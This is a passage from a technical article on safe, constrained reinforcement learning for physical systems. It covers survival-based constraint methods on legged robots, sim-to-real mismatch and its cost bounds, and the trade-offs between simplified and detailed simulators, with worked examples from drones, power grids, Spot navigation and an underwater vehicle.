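where δ_k, between 0 and 1, acts as the probability that the rewards end at step k. For each constraint, the algorithm divides the current violation by a running average of the largest recent ones, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a chosen maximum. δ is the highest of these values across all constraints.

For example, a joint may have a torque limit of 3 newton metres. If the policy exceeds it by 0.5 and the largest recent excess is 1, δ is half its chosen maximum. With a maximum of 0.25, δ is 0.125, and every reward from that step on loses an eighth of its value. A second step like this reduces later rewards to about 77% of their original value. The policy gains by getting back under the limit quickly, so it learns to recover. The method needs only a few extra lines of code, which multiply the reward by 1 − δ and give PPO the number δ where it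 expects a yes or no for "the run has ended".

Rewards must not be negative here, or a violation would benefit the policy by shrinking its future losses. *SoloParkour* (2024), a follow-up that trains the robot to use camera images, adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints, using more than 60 constraints. In simulation on flat ground, the policy earned a total reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. P3O, a method that adds penalties to PPO's objective, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When any violation cut off all further rewards, the total was 0. With more than 60 constraints, an untrained robot breaks at least one almost constantly, which leaves it no rewards to learn from.

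They then trained policies for rough terrain and ran them on the real robot without further training. The robot attempted each obstacle 40 times, ten times with each of four policies.

| Task defined by | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Constraints | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

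Policies in the first row often would not climb the stairs sideways. The version in the second row, which treats following the commanded speed as another constraint, was less cautious and broke the torque limit more often. These are good results for a real machine, although motion-capture cameras supplied its map of the ground. The share of time over the limit also doesn't show by how much the motors exceeded it.

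A policy can still gain by violating a constraint if the violation earns more reward than the policy expects to lose from it. If each step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected future return is about 100, and a violation with δ = 0.05 reduces it by about 5. Chane-Sane and colleagues let δ reach 1 for falls onto the body or knees and for hard foot impacts, and raised the maximum for the other constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 over the course of training.

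### Successors and their limits

Other groups have adopted the method. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses it to train Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point-like feet, before transferring the policy to the real machine. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies it to a robot for work on the Moon and notes that, because the method takes the highest value of δ, breaking several constraints at once is penalized no more than breaking the worst of them alone.

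In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) found a more serious weakness while training a two-armed spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. Each constraint has a single scale, set by its largest recent violations anywhere in the task. If a quantity goes 100 units over its limit during the approach and 1 unit over during the grasp, the violation in the grasp produces only a hundredth of the maximum δ, so the constraint is almost inactive where precision matters most. They split each such constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only around contact, each with its own scale. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

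In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) identified the constrained problem that such methods solve. The policy maximises the reward it earns while it "survives", and the corresponding constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving until a random time, which is about 100 steps away on average when the discount factor is 0.99. Adding a constant to every reward is the same as adding a bonus for survival, which is why a fixed bonus like the one in SoloParkour can enforce a constraint without a multiplier if it is large enough.

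This kind of training still gives a policy little reason to limit damage once a run is very unlikely to survive. In Milosevic and colleagues' version, a run with total violation G survives with probability e^(−λG), where λ sets the strictness. With λ = 1, the survival probability is 0.7% for a total of 5 and practically zero for a total of 500. Reducing the total from 500 to 5 therefore raises the survival probability by less than one percentage point, although it would make an ordinary cost a hundred times lower. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the expected cost can grow without bound while the survival probability stays the same. For quantities that add up, such as fuel or radiation exposure, a cumulative budget is the better tool.

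### Machines that nobody can reset

On a real robot, a reset means that someone walks over and picks it up. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Leave no Trace* that waiting for resets is the main bottleneck for many real tasks, because the robot collects no data in the meantime. To address this, they train two policies together, one that does the task and one that returns the robot to its starting state.

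The second policy, the return policy, can also stop the robot from taking an action. Before each action, the program estimates how likely this policy is to get the robot back afterwards. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the return policy takes over at once. A person has to step in only after several failed attempts to return. The idea builds on *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which lets a learner explore only where a return policy can bring it back.

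In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushes a puck learned its task with half as many resets as the usual method, and a running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. Practising the return also improved performance on the task. When the task was to catch a ball in a cup, a learner without any resets kept the ball in the cup once it was there and never learned to catch it from below.

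These experiments were all simulated, and the estimates are least reliable early on, when the return policy has had little training. Being able to return also doesn't guarantee safety, since a car can knock someone over and still drive back to where it started.

Some systems cannot be reset. A controller that lets a patient's blood glucose fall too low has to raise it again from there, and a power grid keeps running after a line fails. For such systems, a failure rate per simulated run must be converted to a rate over time. Chane-Sane and colleagues' simulated runs last 10 seconds. If 1% of runs that long contained a violation, a machine in continuous use would have one about every 17 minutes, or 86 a day, and each would leave it in a state that training with resets had never covered. Continuous operation also makes a new policy harder to test, because tests such as Tangri and Calliess's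 assume independent runs of the controller already in use.

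## Why can a constraint that holds in simulation fail in the real system?

Suppose a vehicle learns in a simulator to reach a wall as quickly as possible without touching it. It travels at 20 m/s, and its simulated brakes slow it at 8 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 400/16 = 25 metres. The fastest safe policy therefore starts braking 25 metres from the wall, and in the simulator it always stops in time.

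The real brakes slow the vehicle at only 6 m/s². Over the same 25 metres, the square of the speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 6 × 25 = 100, so the vehicle hits the wall at 10 m/s. It would have needed 33.3 metres to stop. This one error in the simulated braking rate makes a policy that never crashes in simulation crash every time in the real vehicle.

A policy may also break constraints that it satisfied in training because the real environment has changed or because someone is attacking the system (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*).

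### Where the real system can differ

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sort the differences between the simulator and the real system by the part of the decision problem they affect: observations, actions, transitions (the dynamics) or rewards. For safety, it helps to treat starting conditions and the behaviour of other agents as separate categories, and to look at the cost as well as the reward. Each row of the table applies one kind of mismatch to the braking policy and leaves the rest of the simulator correct.

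| Mismatch | In the simulator | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The distance reading is exact | The sensor reads 1 m too far | Hits the wall at 4.0 m/s |
| Action delay | The brakes respond at once | They respond 0.1 s later | Hits the wall at 5.7 m/s |
| Dynamics | The brakes slow it by 8 m/s² | They slow it by 6 m/s² | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |
| Initial conditions | It approaches at 20 m/s | It approaches at 22 m/s | Hits the wall at 9.2 m/s |
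| Other agents | People step out at least 25 m ahead | Someone steps out 20 m ahead | Hits the person at 8.9 m/s |
| Cost function | Only a collision has a cost | The vehicle is a bus with standing passengers | Stops in time, but passengers fall |

Several mismatches can occur together. With the faulty sensor, the delay and the weak brakes, the vehicle hits the wall at 11.7 m/s.

A simulator can give the policy the exact and complete state, while real readings may be partial, noisy, late or blocked by an object, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*. Most simulators also assume that an action takes effect immediately, according to Da and colleagues, but real mechanical parts take time to respond. Timing errors can be hard to notice. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that the published evaluation code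 for one simulator of a four-legged robot fed the simulator every joint command one step late.

A mismatch in initial conditions does less harm if the policy has learned to adapt to them. For example, a policy that observes its own speed could brake earlier at 22 m/s, but only if it has learned how speed affects stopping distance.

The behaviour of other agents is formally part of the dynamics, since it helps determine the next state. Da and colleagues give the example of traffic-light controllers that learn in a simulator and then perform poorly in real traffic.

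An incomplete cost function is a different problem, because the policy does satisfy the constraint it was given. Da and colleagues point out that researchers tend to design rewards around an accessible simulator instead of measuring the real world, so the rewards can miss real cases. The same can happen with costs. More training won't help the bus passengers, because nothing in the simulator distinguishes a gentle stop from a violent one.

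### Why training makes the errors worse

A constraint fails when the simulator is too optimistic. A pessimistic error does little harm. If the real brakes decelerated the vehicle at 9 m/s², harder than the simulated ones, it would stop 2.8 metres short of the wall and lose only a little time. Even if errors were equally likely in both directions, training would favour the harmful ones in two ways.

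One reason is that the reward pushes the policy to the edge of the constraint. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s is 33.3 metres from a wall and must stop there. It takes 2.9 seconds if it brakes late at 8 m/s², and 3.3 seconds if it brakes steadily at 6 m/s². The gentler policy would have been safe with the real brakes, but in the simulator it takes 0.4 seconds longer and prevents no collisions. Training therefore removes the safety margin that would have absorbed the simulator's error.

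When the constraint is a cost budget and unsafe behaviour earns reward, Lagrangian training tends to bring the policy's cost close to the budget. A policy that uses its whole budget in simulation will exceed it in reality if the simulator underestimates the policy's cost at all.

As and colleagues construct an example in which a policy meets its constraint in simulation but violates it in reality, no matter how accurate the simulators are. The policy chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one. Either can lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability ½ + ε and the cautious action with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The bold action earns more reward and its simulated cost equals the budget, so the trained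 policy takes it. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the budget is 50.5 but the bold action's real cost is 51.5. Training across many simulators doesn't help, because they all have the same error.

A constraint can also fail because the policy selects actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose two roads lead to the wall and the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² on both, but the simulator uses 5 on the first and 7 on the second. The simulator is right on average. The policy takes the second road because it can brake later there, 28.6 metres from the wall, and the real vehicle hits the wall at 7.6 m/s. A learner that compares thousands of ways of moving has many more chances to find one that the simulator overrates.

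### Policies that profit from impossible physics

In the extreme case, the best policy in the simulator depends on something that can't happen in reality. Researchers in digital evolution, where a program repeatedly varies simulated creatures and keeps those with the best scores, have known this for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts selected from 90 submissions, and one of its four categories covers evolution that exploited unknown bugs. In some of the physics cases, creatures exploited errors in Euler integration, the simplest way to advance a simulation by one time step.

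Euler integration computes the new position from the old speed, and the new speed from the old position. For a weight on a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second and h is the time step in seconds. With ω = 10 and h = 0.01, the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in 0.7 seconds. A creature that swings a limb quickly can therefore gain energy from the integration error. In another case, the time step depended on the creature's size, so evolution could also change the size of the error.

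Better integration methods avoid this error, but physics engines still make others, especially when objects touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audited robot benchmarks and replayed failed attempts with different contact settings. In a task where the robot places a can in a basket, changing the distance at which the engine begins to compute contact turned 19 of 21 failures into successes. The errors in that audit made the policies fail, and there is no sign that the policies had learned to exploit them, but a policy trained in the same engine could learn to do so.

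Singh documents a recent case of exploitation in a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts a robot's next state and uses each prediction as input for the next. Singh rebuilt a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, trained three versions of it on recordings of walking, and trained a policy inside each. In these simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

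The three policies that failed had scored higher in training than one that rarely fell. They earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in their own simulators, while a policy trained in the original published simulator earned 2.07 and fell in only 10% of the physics episodes. Singh attributes the failure largely to the recorded data, which cover 10,000 time steps without a fall, so the networks never learned what leads to one. The failed policies then moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the published walking policy. This was a sim-to-sim test with a hand-built physics model, so it doesn't show how the policies would behave on a real robot.

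Penalizing the policy where the simulator is uncertain is one remedy, but too large a penalty can teach the policy to end episodes early. In a later experiment, Singh trained a simulator on 6 million steps and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the simulator's five prediction heads disagreed. The penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to avoid further penalties by ending the episode. Its simulated episodes shortened from 228 steps to 1 during training.

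### How much the expected cost can change

If engineers know how far the simulated dynamics differ from the real ones, they can calculate a limit on the increase in cost. Tangri and Calliess do this with a version of a classic result, the simulation lemma. They measure the difference between two probability distributions by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

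The bound depends on two such distances. The first, ε0, is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of starting states. The second, εT, is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, with later visits discounted.

Each step has a cost between 0 and c_max, so the discounted cost from any state onwards is between 0 and M = c_max/(1 − γ). With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, M is 100. Suppose the simulator is wrong about a single transition by a distance δ, meaning that it sends a share δ of the probability to the wrong states, and is right about everything else. At worst, those states have no future cost and the correct ones have the maximum, M, so the error changes the expected future cost by at most δM.

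To cover a whole run, replace the simulated transitions with real ones one at a time. Compare a run whose first k transitions are simulated with a run whose first k + 1 are simulated, where all later transitions are real. The two differ in only one transition, and its consequences begin at step k + 1, so they count γ^(k+1) as much. If δ_k is the average distance at step k, their expected costs differ by at most γ^(k+1) δ_k M. Adding these differences over all k gives γ·εT·M/(1 − γ). A difference in starting states adds at most ε0·M, so the total change in expected cost is at most

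c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε0 + γ·εT/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, ε0 = 0 and εT = 0.001, this is 100 × 99 × 0.001 = 9.9. So if the dynamics differ by a tenth of a percent per step, the cost can rise by 9.9 out of a maximum of 100. To guarantee a real cost of at most 25, an engineer would have to train the policy to a simulated cost of at most 15.1.

### Why errors compound

A wrong transition puts the system in a different state, so everything that follows can differ too. The factor 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it appears twice in the bound. One factor reflects how many opportunities there are for an error, and the other reflects how much cost can follow each error. The error therefore grows quadratically with the effective horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

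The bound can even exceed the largest possible cost. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The usual proof lets a new share of the probability go wrong at every step, forever, so eventually more than all of it has gone wrong. They instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. If the distance is at most δ in every state, at least a share (1 − δ)^t still overlaps after t steps. When the two systems have the same cost function, this gives the bound

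c_max/(1 − γ) − c_max/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two for c_max = 1 and identical starting states.

| Discount factor | Distance per step | Largest possible cost | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

The tighter bound needs a stronger assumption, because it requires a limit on the distance in every state, while εT is only an average over the states the policy visits.

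### A small error can break an absolute guarantee

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound can't be improved with a two-state example that reaches it. Their example uses rewards, but it also works with costs. In the simulator, a machine stays in a safe state forever. In reality, it has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering an unsafe state, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its expected cost is 9.0, the value in the table.

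The expected cost is this high because the machine never recovers. If it instead returned to the safe state after one step, the expected cost would be only about 0.1, even though the distance between simulator and reality would still be 0.001. The usual bound of 9.9 would then be about a hundred times too high. The bound is loose for most real systems because it covers the worst case, in which every error leads from the best possible future to the worst and no two errors cancel out.

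The same small error is serious when the constraint allows no violations. The machine that recovers would easily meet a cost budget of 1. It never violates the constraint in the simulator, but most of its real 1,000-step runs contain at least one violation.

Expected cost weights each violation by its probability, so a rare violation barely changes it. A guarantee of no violations, however, fails if any violation is possible. If the simulator gives a violation a probability of zero but its real probability is one in a million per step, the guarantee is false, even though the expected cost rises by only about 0.0001. At 50 steps per second, the violation would happen about once every 5.6 hours.

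A limit on the probability of a violation over a whole run lies in between. By the same step-by-step replacement, a distance of δ per step can raise this probability by at most δ times the number of steps. To keep the increase below 1% over 1,000 steps, the distance has to be below 0.00001 per step.

### Counting how far off a prediction is

Total variation distance has a serious drawback for physical systems, because it ignores how far apart two predictions are. If the braking vehicle acts 50 times a second, its speed after one step of braking is 19.84 m/s in the simulator and 19.88 m/s in reality. These speeds are close, but without randomness their distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. If that is true at every step, the bound is 9,900, even though the quantity it bounds can't exceed 100.

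As and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, D_W, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For the two speeds above, it is about 0.04. Their Lemma 4.1 gives the bound

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γ·L_C/(1 − γ) × average D_W

Here L_C is the largest change in expected future cost per unit change in the state. The simulated cost is an average over the randomised simulators used in training. The average of D_W weights each state and action by how often the policy visits it in those simulators.

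Like εT, this average ignores errors in states the policy never reaches, so engineers don't need a simulator that is accurate everywhere. But a simulator can therefore be accurate for one policy and inaccurate for another. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published ANYmal D simulator on data from the physics model. On test data from an existing walking policy, all 18 predicted the motion better than the original simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet for 13 of the copies, most of the new policies trained in them failed to walk in the physics model.

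The Wasserstein bound can be very loose near the edge of a constraint, where L_C can be very large. In the braking example, a vehicle that brakes 25 metres from the wall stops in time, while one that brakes a centimetre later touches it. If the expected future cost rises from 0 to 1 over that centimetre, L_C is 100 per metre. With an average position error of 1 millimetre per step, the bound allows the expected cost to increase by 99 × 100 × 0.001 = 9.9, even if the vehicle can hit the wall only once, at a cost of 1. As and colleagues assume that L_C is finite, but maximising the reward pushes the policy towards the states where L_C is largest.

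Engineers also can't calculate the bound before deployment, because both L_C and the distance to the real dynamics are unknown without real data. The training method of As and colleagues therefore replaces these two quantities with an estimate based on how much the randomised simulators' predictions differ.

### What the bounds leave out

Both bounds compare two systems with the same states, actions and cost function. Some mismatches in the first table fit this description only after an engineer extends the model. The engineer can include a delay by adding the most recent commands to the state, and has to model a faulty sensor's readings as well as the true distance. If the simulator has no variable for something that matters, such as brake temperature, the comparison is incomplete.

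Both bounds also treat the real dynamics as fixed. But brakes wear out, and other drivers get used to a cautious vehicle and start to cut in front of it, so a distance measured on the first day may be too small a year later. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics among the limitations of their method.

Neither bound covers a hazard that the cost function omits. If the simulator reproduces the bus's motion perfectly, ε0, εT and D_W are all zero, and the real cost equals the simulated cost. The passengers still fall, but both costs are zero because the bus never touches the wall.

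## Is a detailed simulator a safer place to train than a simplified model?

A detailed simulator is not always safer. It can reproduce more of the hazards the real system will meet, so a policy can learn to avoid them. But it runs more slowly, has more parameters that can be wrong, and is usually too complicated for proofs. A simplified model leaves out some hazards, which is acceptable only if they don't affect the constraint or if another part of the real system deals with them.

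### Five models of the same drone

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, can only push in the direction its body points, so it has to tilt backwards before it can brake. The simplest model ignores this and treats the drone as a point mass that can accelerate in any direction on command. In *DiffAero*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a drone simulator with four models, from a point mass to a fully rotating body. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy* (2024) uses a more detailed model, whose state has 17 numbers.

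| Model | State | Simplifying assumption | Example of a missing hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Position, velocity | Acceleration follows the command at once | Late braking |
| Point mass with lag | Also acceleration | Acceleration approaches the command at a fixed rate | Loss of balance |
| Body with direct control of turning | Also orientation | The drone reaches the commanded turning speed at once | Overshoot after a turn |
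| Full rotation | Also turning speed | The propellers deliver thrust and torque at once | Slow motors |
| Full rotation with motors | Also four motor speeds | Thrust depends only on motor speed | Disturbed air near a wall |

Suppose the drone flies towards a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². In the plain point-mass model, it stops in v²/(2a) = 2.5 metres. If the braking builds up gradually, with a time constant τ of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is v²/(2a) + vτ − aτ²/2, or 2.98 metres. A policy that learned to brake at the last moment in the plain model would hit the wall, but adding the lag to the model as a single parameter corrects the error.

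Simulating full rotation made learning harder in DiffAero's tests, and policies learned faster and more stably on the point-mass models. DiffAero trained policies on the point-mass model with lag, varying the lag over a range calibrated to the real drone. When these policies flew the real drone to a target position, its speed closely matched the simulated speed.

### What engineers can prove about each model

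The plain point mass is simple enough for a proof that covers every state. Let d be the distance to the wall and define h = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking, d shrinks at rate v and v falls at rate a, so h changes at rate −v + va/a = 0. A controller that brakes fully as soon as h reaches zero therefore never hits the wall from any starting distance and speed where h isn't already negative.

In the 17-number model, the stopping distance also depends on the drone's tilt, turning speed and motor speeds, and no simple formula covers them all. A grid of states would be far too large to check, as it was for the 29-joint humanoid, so engineers run the simulator from a sample of states. They can estimate a failure rate this way, but they can't rule out failure in the states they didn't try.

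The proof for the point mass covers only the braking rule, though, not policies trained in the same model. A neural network trained there still needs its own proof, a safety filter that enforces the rule, or a measurement of its constraint violations over many runs.

### Two models of the same power grid

Grid engineers face a similar choice. Power flows along a line because the alternating voltages at its two ends are slightly out of step. For a line without losses, the flow is

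P = (V₁V₂/x) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages, θ₁ and θ₂ their phase angles, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. *Linearised power flow* assumes that every voltage stays at its normal value, scaled to 1, and that the angle differences are small. The equation then becomes P = (θ₁ − θ₂)/x. At an angle difference of 10 degrees, this overstates the flow by only 0.5%.

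In the linear model, the flow on each line is a weighted sum of the power that enters the grid at each point. Suppose two solar farms each produce between 80 and 120 megawatts, and their weights for a certain line are 0.6 and −0.3. The flow is at most 0.6 × 120 − 0.3 × 80 = 48 megawatts. This calculation covers every combination of outputs, so a line rated for 50 megawatts can't overload in the model. Random samples of the outputs would rarely include the exact worst case.

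The linear model keeps every voltage fixed, so a policy trained in it can never break a voltage limit there. It also omits the physical limit on how much power a line can carry. If a line's reactance x is 0.5, the real line can carry at most 2 units of power, at an angle difference of 90 degrees, but a policy could schedule 2.5 in the linear model. A detailed grid simulator can include voltages, losses and the swings of generators after a fault, but engineers have to search for the worst case instead of calculating it.

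### A guarantee that carries over to a fuller model

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) derives a guarantee for policies that train on a simplified model and run on a fuller one. It divides the system into an outer state, such as a drone's position and velocity, and an inner state, such as its tilt and turning speed. The inner state affects the outer state, but not the other way round.

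The policy trains on a reduced model that contains only the outer state. It chooses a tilt at each step, and the reduced model assumes that the drone takes that tilt immediately. In the full system, the policy's choice becomes a command, and a low-level controller moves the actual tilt towards it. The theorem guarantees that the outer state stays in the safe set at every step from 0 to T with probability at least

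1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Largest expected number of unsafe steps per run in the reduced model | 0.05 |
| e₀ | Expected gap between the actual and commanded inner state at the start | 0.1 |
| α | Share of the gap that remains after one step | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| β | Gap added by each unit of change in the command | 0.2 |
| D | Limit on the total expected change in the command over the run | 1 |
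| L | Largest effect of a unit gap on the probabilities of the next outer state | 0.1 |

The proof starts in the reduced model, where the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of any violation is also at most δ. In the full system, a gap of size e changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most Le in total variation distance. The probability of a violation over the whole run can therefore rise by at most L times the sum of the gaps.

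The initial gap shrinks by a factor of α at each step, so it contributes the geometric series e₀(1 + α + α² + …) = e₀/(1 − α) to that sum. Each change in the command adds β times its size to the gap, and this addition shrinks in the same way, so all the changes together contribute at most βD/(1 − α).

With the example values, L(e₀ + βD) = 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.03. A good controller with α = 0.5 reduces the guarantee by 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, which leaves 0.89. The guarantee is 0.80 with α = 0.8 and 0.65 with α = 0.9. Above about α = 0.97 it falls below zero and no longer guarantees anything. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, the gap halves every 0.05 seconds with α = 0.5 and about every third of a second with α = 0.9.

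Rabiei and colleagues suggest using the formula to decide how strict training should be. To guarantee 90% safety with α = 0.5, an engineer has to reduce δ from 0.05 to 0.04. But no amount of training can guarantee 95%, because imperfect tracking alone lowers the guarantee by 6 percentage points. The engineer would need a better low-level controller or a policy that changes its commands more gently.

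### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the reduced model is exactly right about everything except the delay in the inner state. Both models must start from the same distribution of positions and velocities, and when the drone has the commanded tilt, they must give the same probabilities for its next position and velocity. The result therefore covers the error from leaving out rotation, but not an error in the drone's mass or an unexpected wind.

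It also requires a finite L. A system without noise has no finite L, because the total variation distance is then 1 for even the smallest difference. Rabiei and colleagues give Gaussian noise as an example where the assumption holds, but the equations for their test drone contain no noise.

Even with noise, L can be large. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a tilt error of ε radians changes the test drone's horizontal speed by about 9.81 × 0.05 × ε = 0.49ε m/s. For small differences, the total variation distance between two Gaussians is about 0.4 times the difference in their means divided by their standard deviation. If gusts change the speed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s per step, L is about 0.4 × 0.49/0.05 = 3.9 per radian. With the other example values, this makes the guarantee negative even for α = 0.5.

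Long runs also weaken the guarantee, because D grows each time the drone adjusts its tilt. If D reaches 10 over a longer flight and α is 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.89 to 0.53.

### The drone experiment

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated 1-kilogram drone that moves in a vertical plane. It had to fly to a point 9 metres across and 9 metres up without going beyond 9 metres horizontally. The goal is on the edge of the safe area, so any horizontal overshoot is a violation. They trained a policy with Lagrangian PPO on the reduced model, then ran it on the full model with a separate controller for the tilt.

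They varied the tilt controller's natural frequency, which sets how quickly it reacts, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio, which sets how well it suppresses oscillation, from 0.2 to 1. A textbook second-order system overshoots a sudden change of target by 53% at a damping ratio of 0.2 and by about 9% at 0.6.

Each combination ran from 100 starting states. Violations occurred only when the natural frequency was at most 5 and the damping ratio at most 0.6, which was also where the tilt followed its commands worst. This fits the theorem's prediction that better tracking preserves safety, but it doesn't test the size of the bound, since Rabiei and colleagues report no values for L, α, β or D. Even for the other combinations, 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

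The training constraint was much looser than the theorem requires. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole run to δ, but the training code applied a limit of 0.025 to the discounted cost averaged over the steps. In a run of 200 steps, that allows at least 5 unsafe steps, whereas the theorem would allow 0.025. To apply the theorem to a policy trained this way, an engineer would first have to measure its unsafe steps per run in the reduced model.

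### When less detail worked better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Truong, Rudolph and colleagues challenged the assumption that more realistic physics improves transfer. They trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. The policy chose a walking speed and direction once a second. A *kinematic* simulator moved the robot straight to the resulting position, without modelling legs or forces. A *dynamic* simulator ran a leg controller and computed contact forces 240 times a second.

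They then tested the policies on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of policy. Spot's own collision avoidance stayed on and was set to activate at 10 centimetres, so the researchers counted how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Reached the goal | Actions per run | Close approaches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
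| Kinematic (Habitat) | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Kinematic with measured motion errors (Habitat) | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |
| Dynamic (iGibson) | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Dynamic (Habitat) | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |

The dynamic policies took longer, which gave them more chances to come close to something. But even per action, the dynamic Habitat policies had about three times as many close approaches as the kinematic ones.

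Speed explains part of the result. In a comparison on another simulated robot, the kinematic policy collected ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. Inaccurate physics in the detailed simulators explains the rest. Spot's leg controller is closed-source, so the dynamic simulators used a different one, and the policies adapted to its behaviour. The experiment therefore compares leaving the legs out with modelling them incorrectly, and an accurate leg model might have done better.

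Truong and colleagues could leave the legs out of their simulation because Spot's controller already kept the robot upright. A policy can't learn to avoid falls in a simulator where the robot can't fall. They themselves write that walking controllers and dexterous manipulation need high-fidelity simulation.

Drone research supports the same approach. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a drone policy on a point-mass model with a calibrated delay and air drag, and left rotation to a conventional flight controller. The drone flew through real forests at up to 20 m/s, twice as fast as the best earlier method. It succeeded 90% of the time in complex environments, against 60% for the earlier method, which is impressive for agile flight but too low if every failure is a crash near people.

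In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein and Masetty (2026) draw on the development of the Apollo humanoid robot to argue that the realistic limits in a detailed simulator can also prevent a policy from exploring enough to learn. They add that measurements used to calibrate one simulator may not carry over to another, because the two can solve the same physics differently.

### When the missing detail mattered

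In July 2026, an experiment with an underwater vehicle gave the opposite result. Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, trained policies with three models of water resistance. One treated the vehicle as a simple box, and another used measurements from 89 trials in which the real vehicle coasted to a stop. These two models calculated drag separately for each direction of motion, although moving in one direction can also push or turn a vehicle in another.

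The most detailed model came from fluid simulations, which took about 100 seconds per sample. Roche and colleagues ran about 273,000 of these simulations and trained two small neural networks to predict the resulting forces 700,000 times faster. In the ocean, the policy trained with these networks had 19% lower median tracking error than the box-model policy and used 31% less control effort.

They then added 0.907 kilograms to the back of the vehicle and tested it in a tank. All three policies had been trained with variations in volume and balance calculated to cover the extra weight. The policy trained with the detailed model reached all 15 waypoints over five trials, while the other two reached none. In simulation, the policy based on the coasting trials had earned about as much reward with these variations as without them, so its simulator had wrongly predicted that it would succeed.

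This result comes from one vehicle with one added weight, and missing a waypoint isn't a safety violation. Still, it shows that a simplified model can fail without any warning in the simulated results. It also suggests that varying a model's parameters can't make up for forces the model leaves out.

The underwater result probably differs from Spot's because of what each policy controlled. Spot's policy chose a walking speed, and a proven controller worked out how to move the legs. The underwater policy set the thrusters directly, so no other controller could correct for the wrong drag. Rabiei and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this explanation, since its simplified model is safe only as long as the low-level controller tracks the model's commands well.

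### Using the detailed simulator as a test

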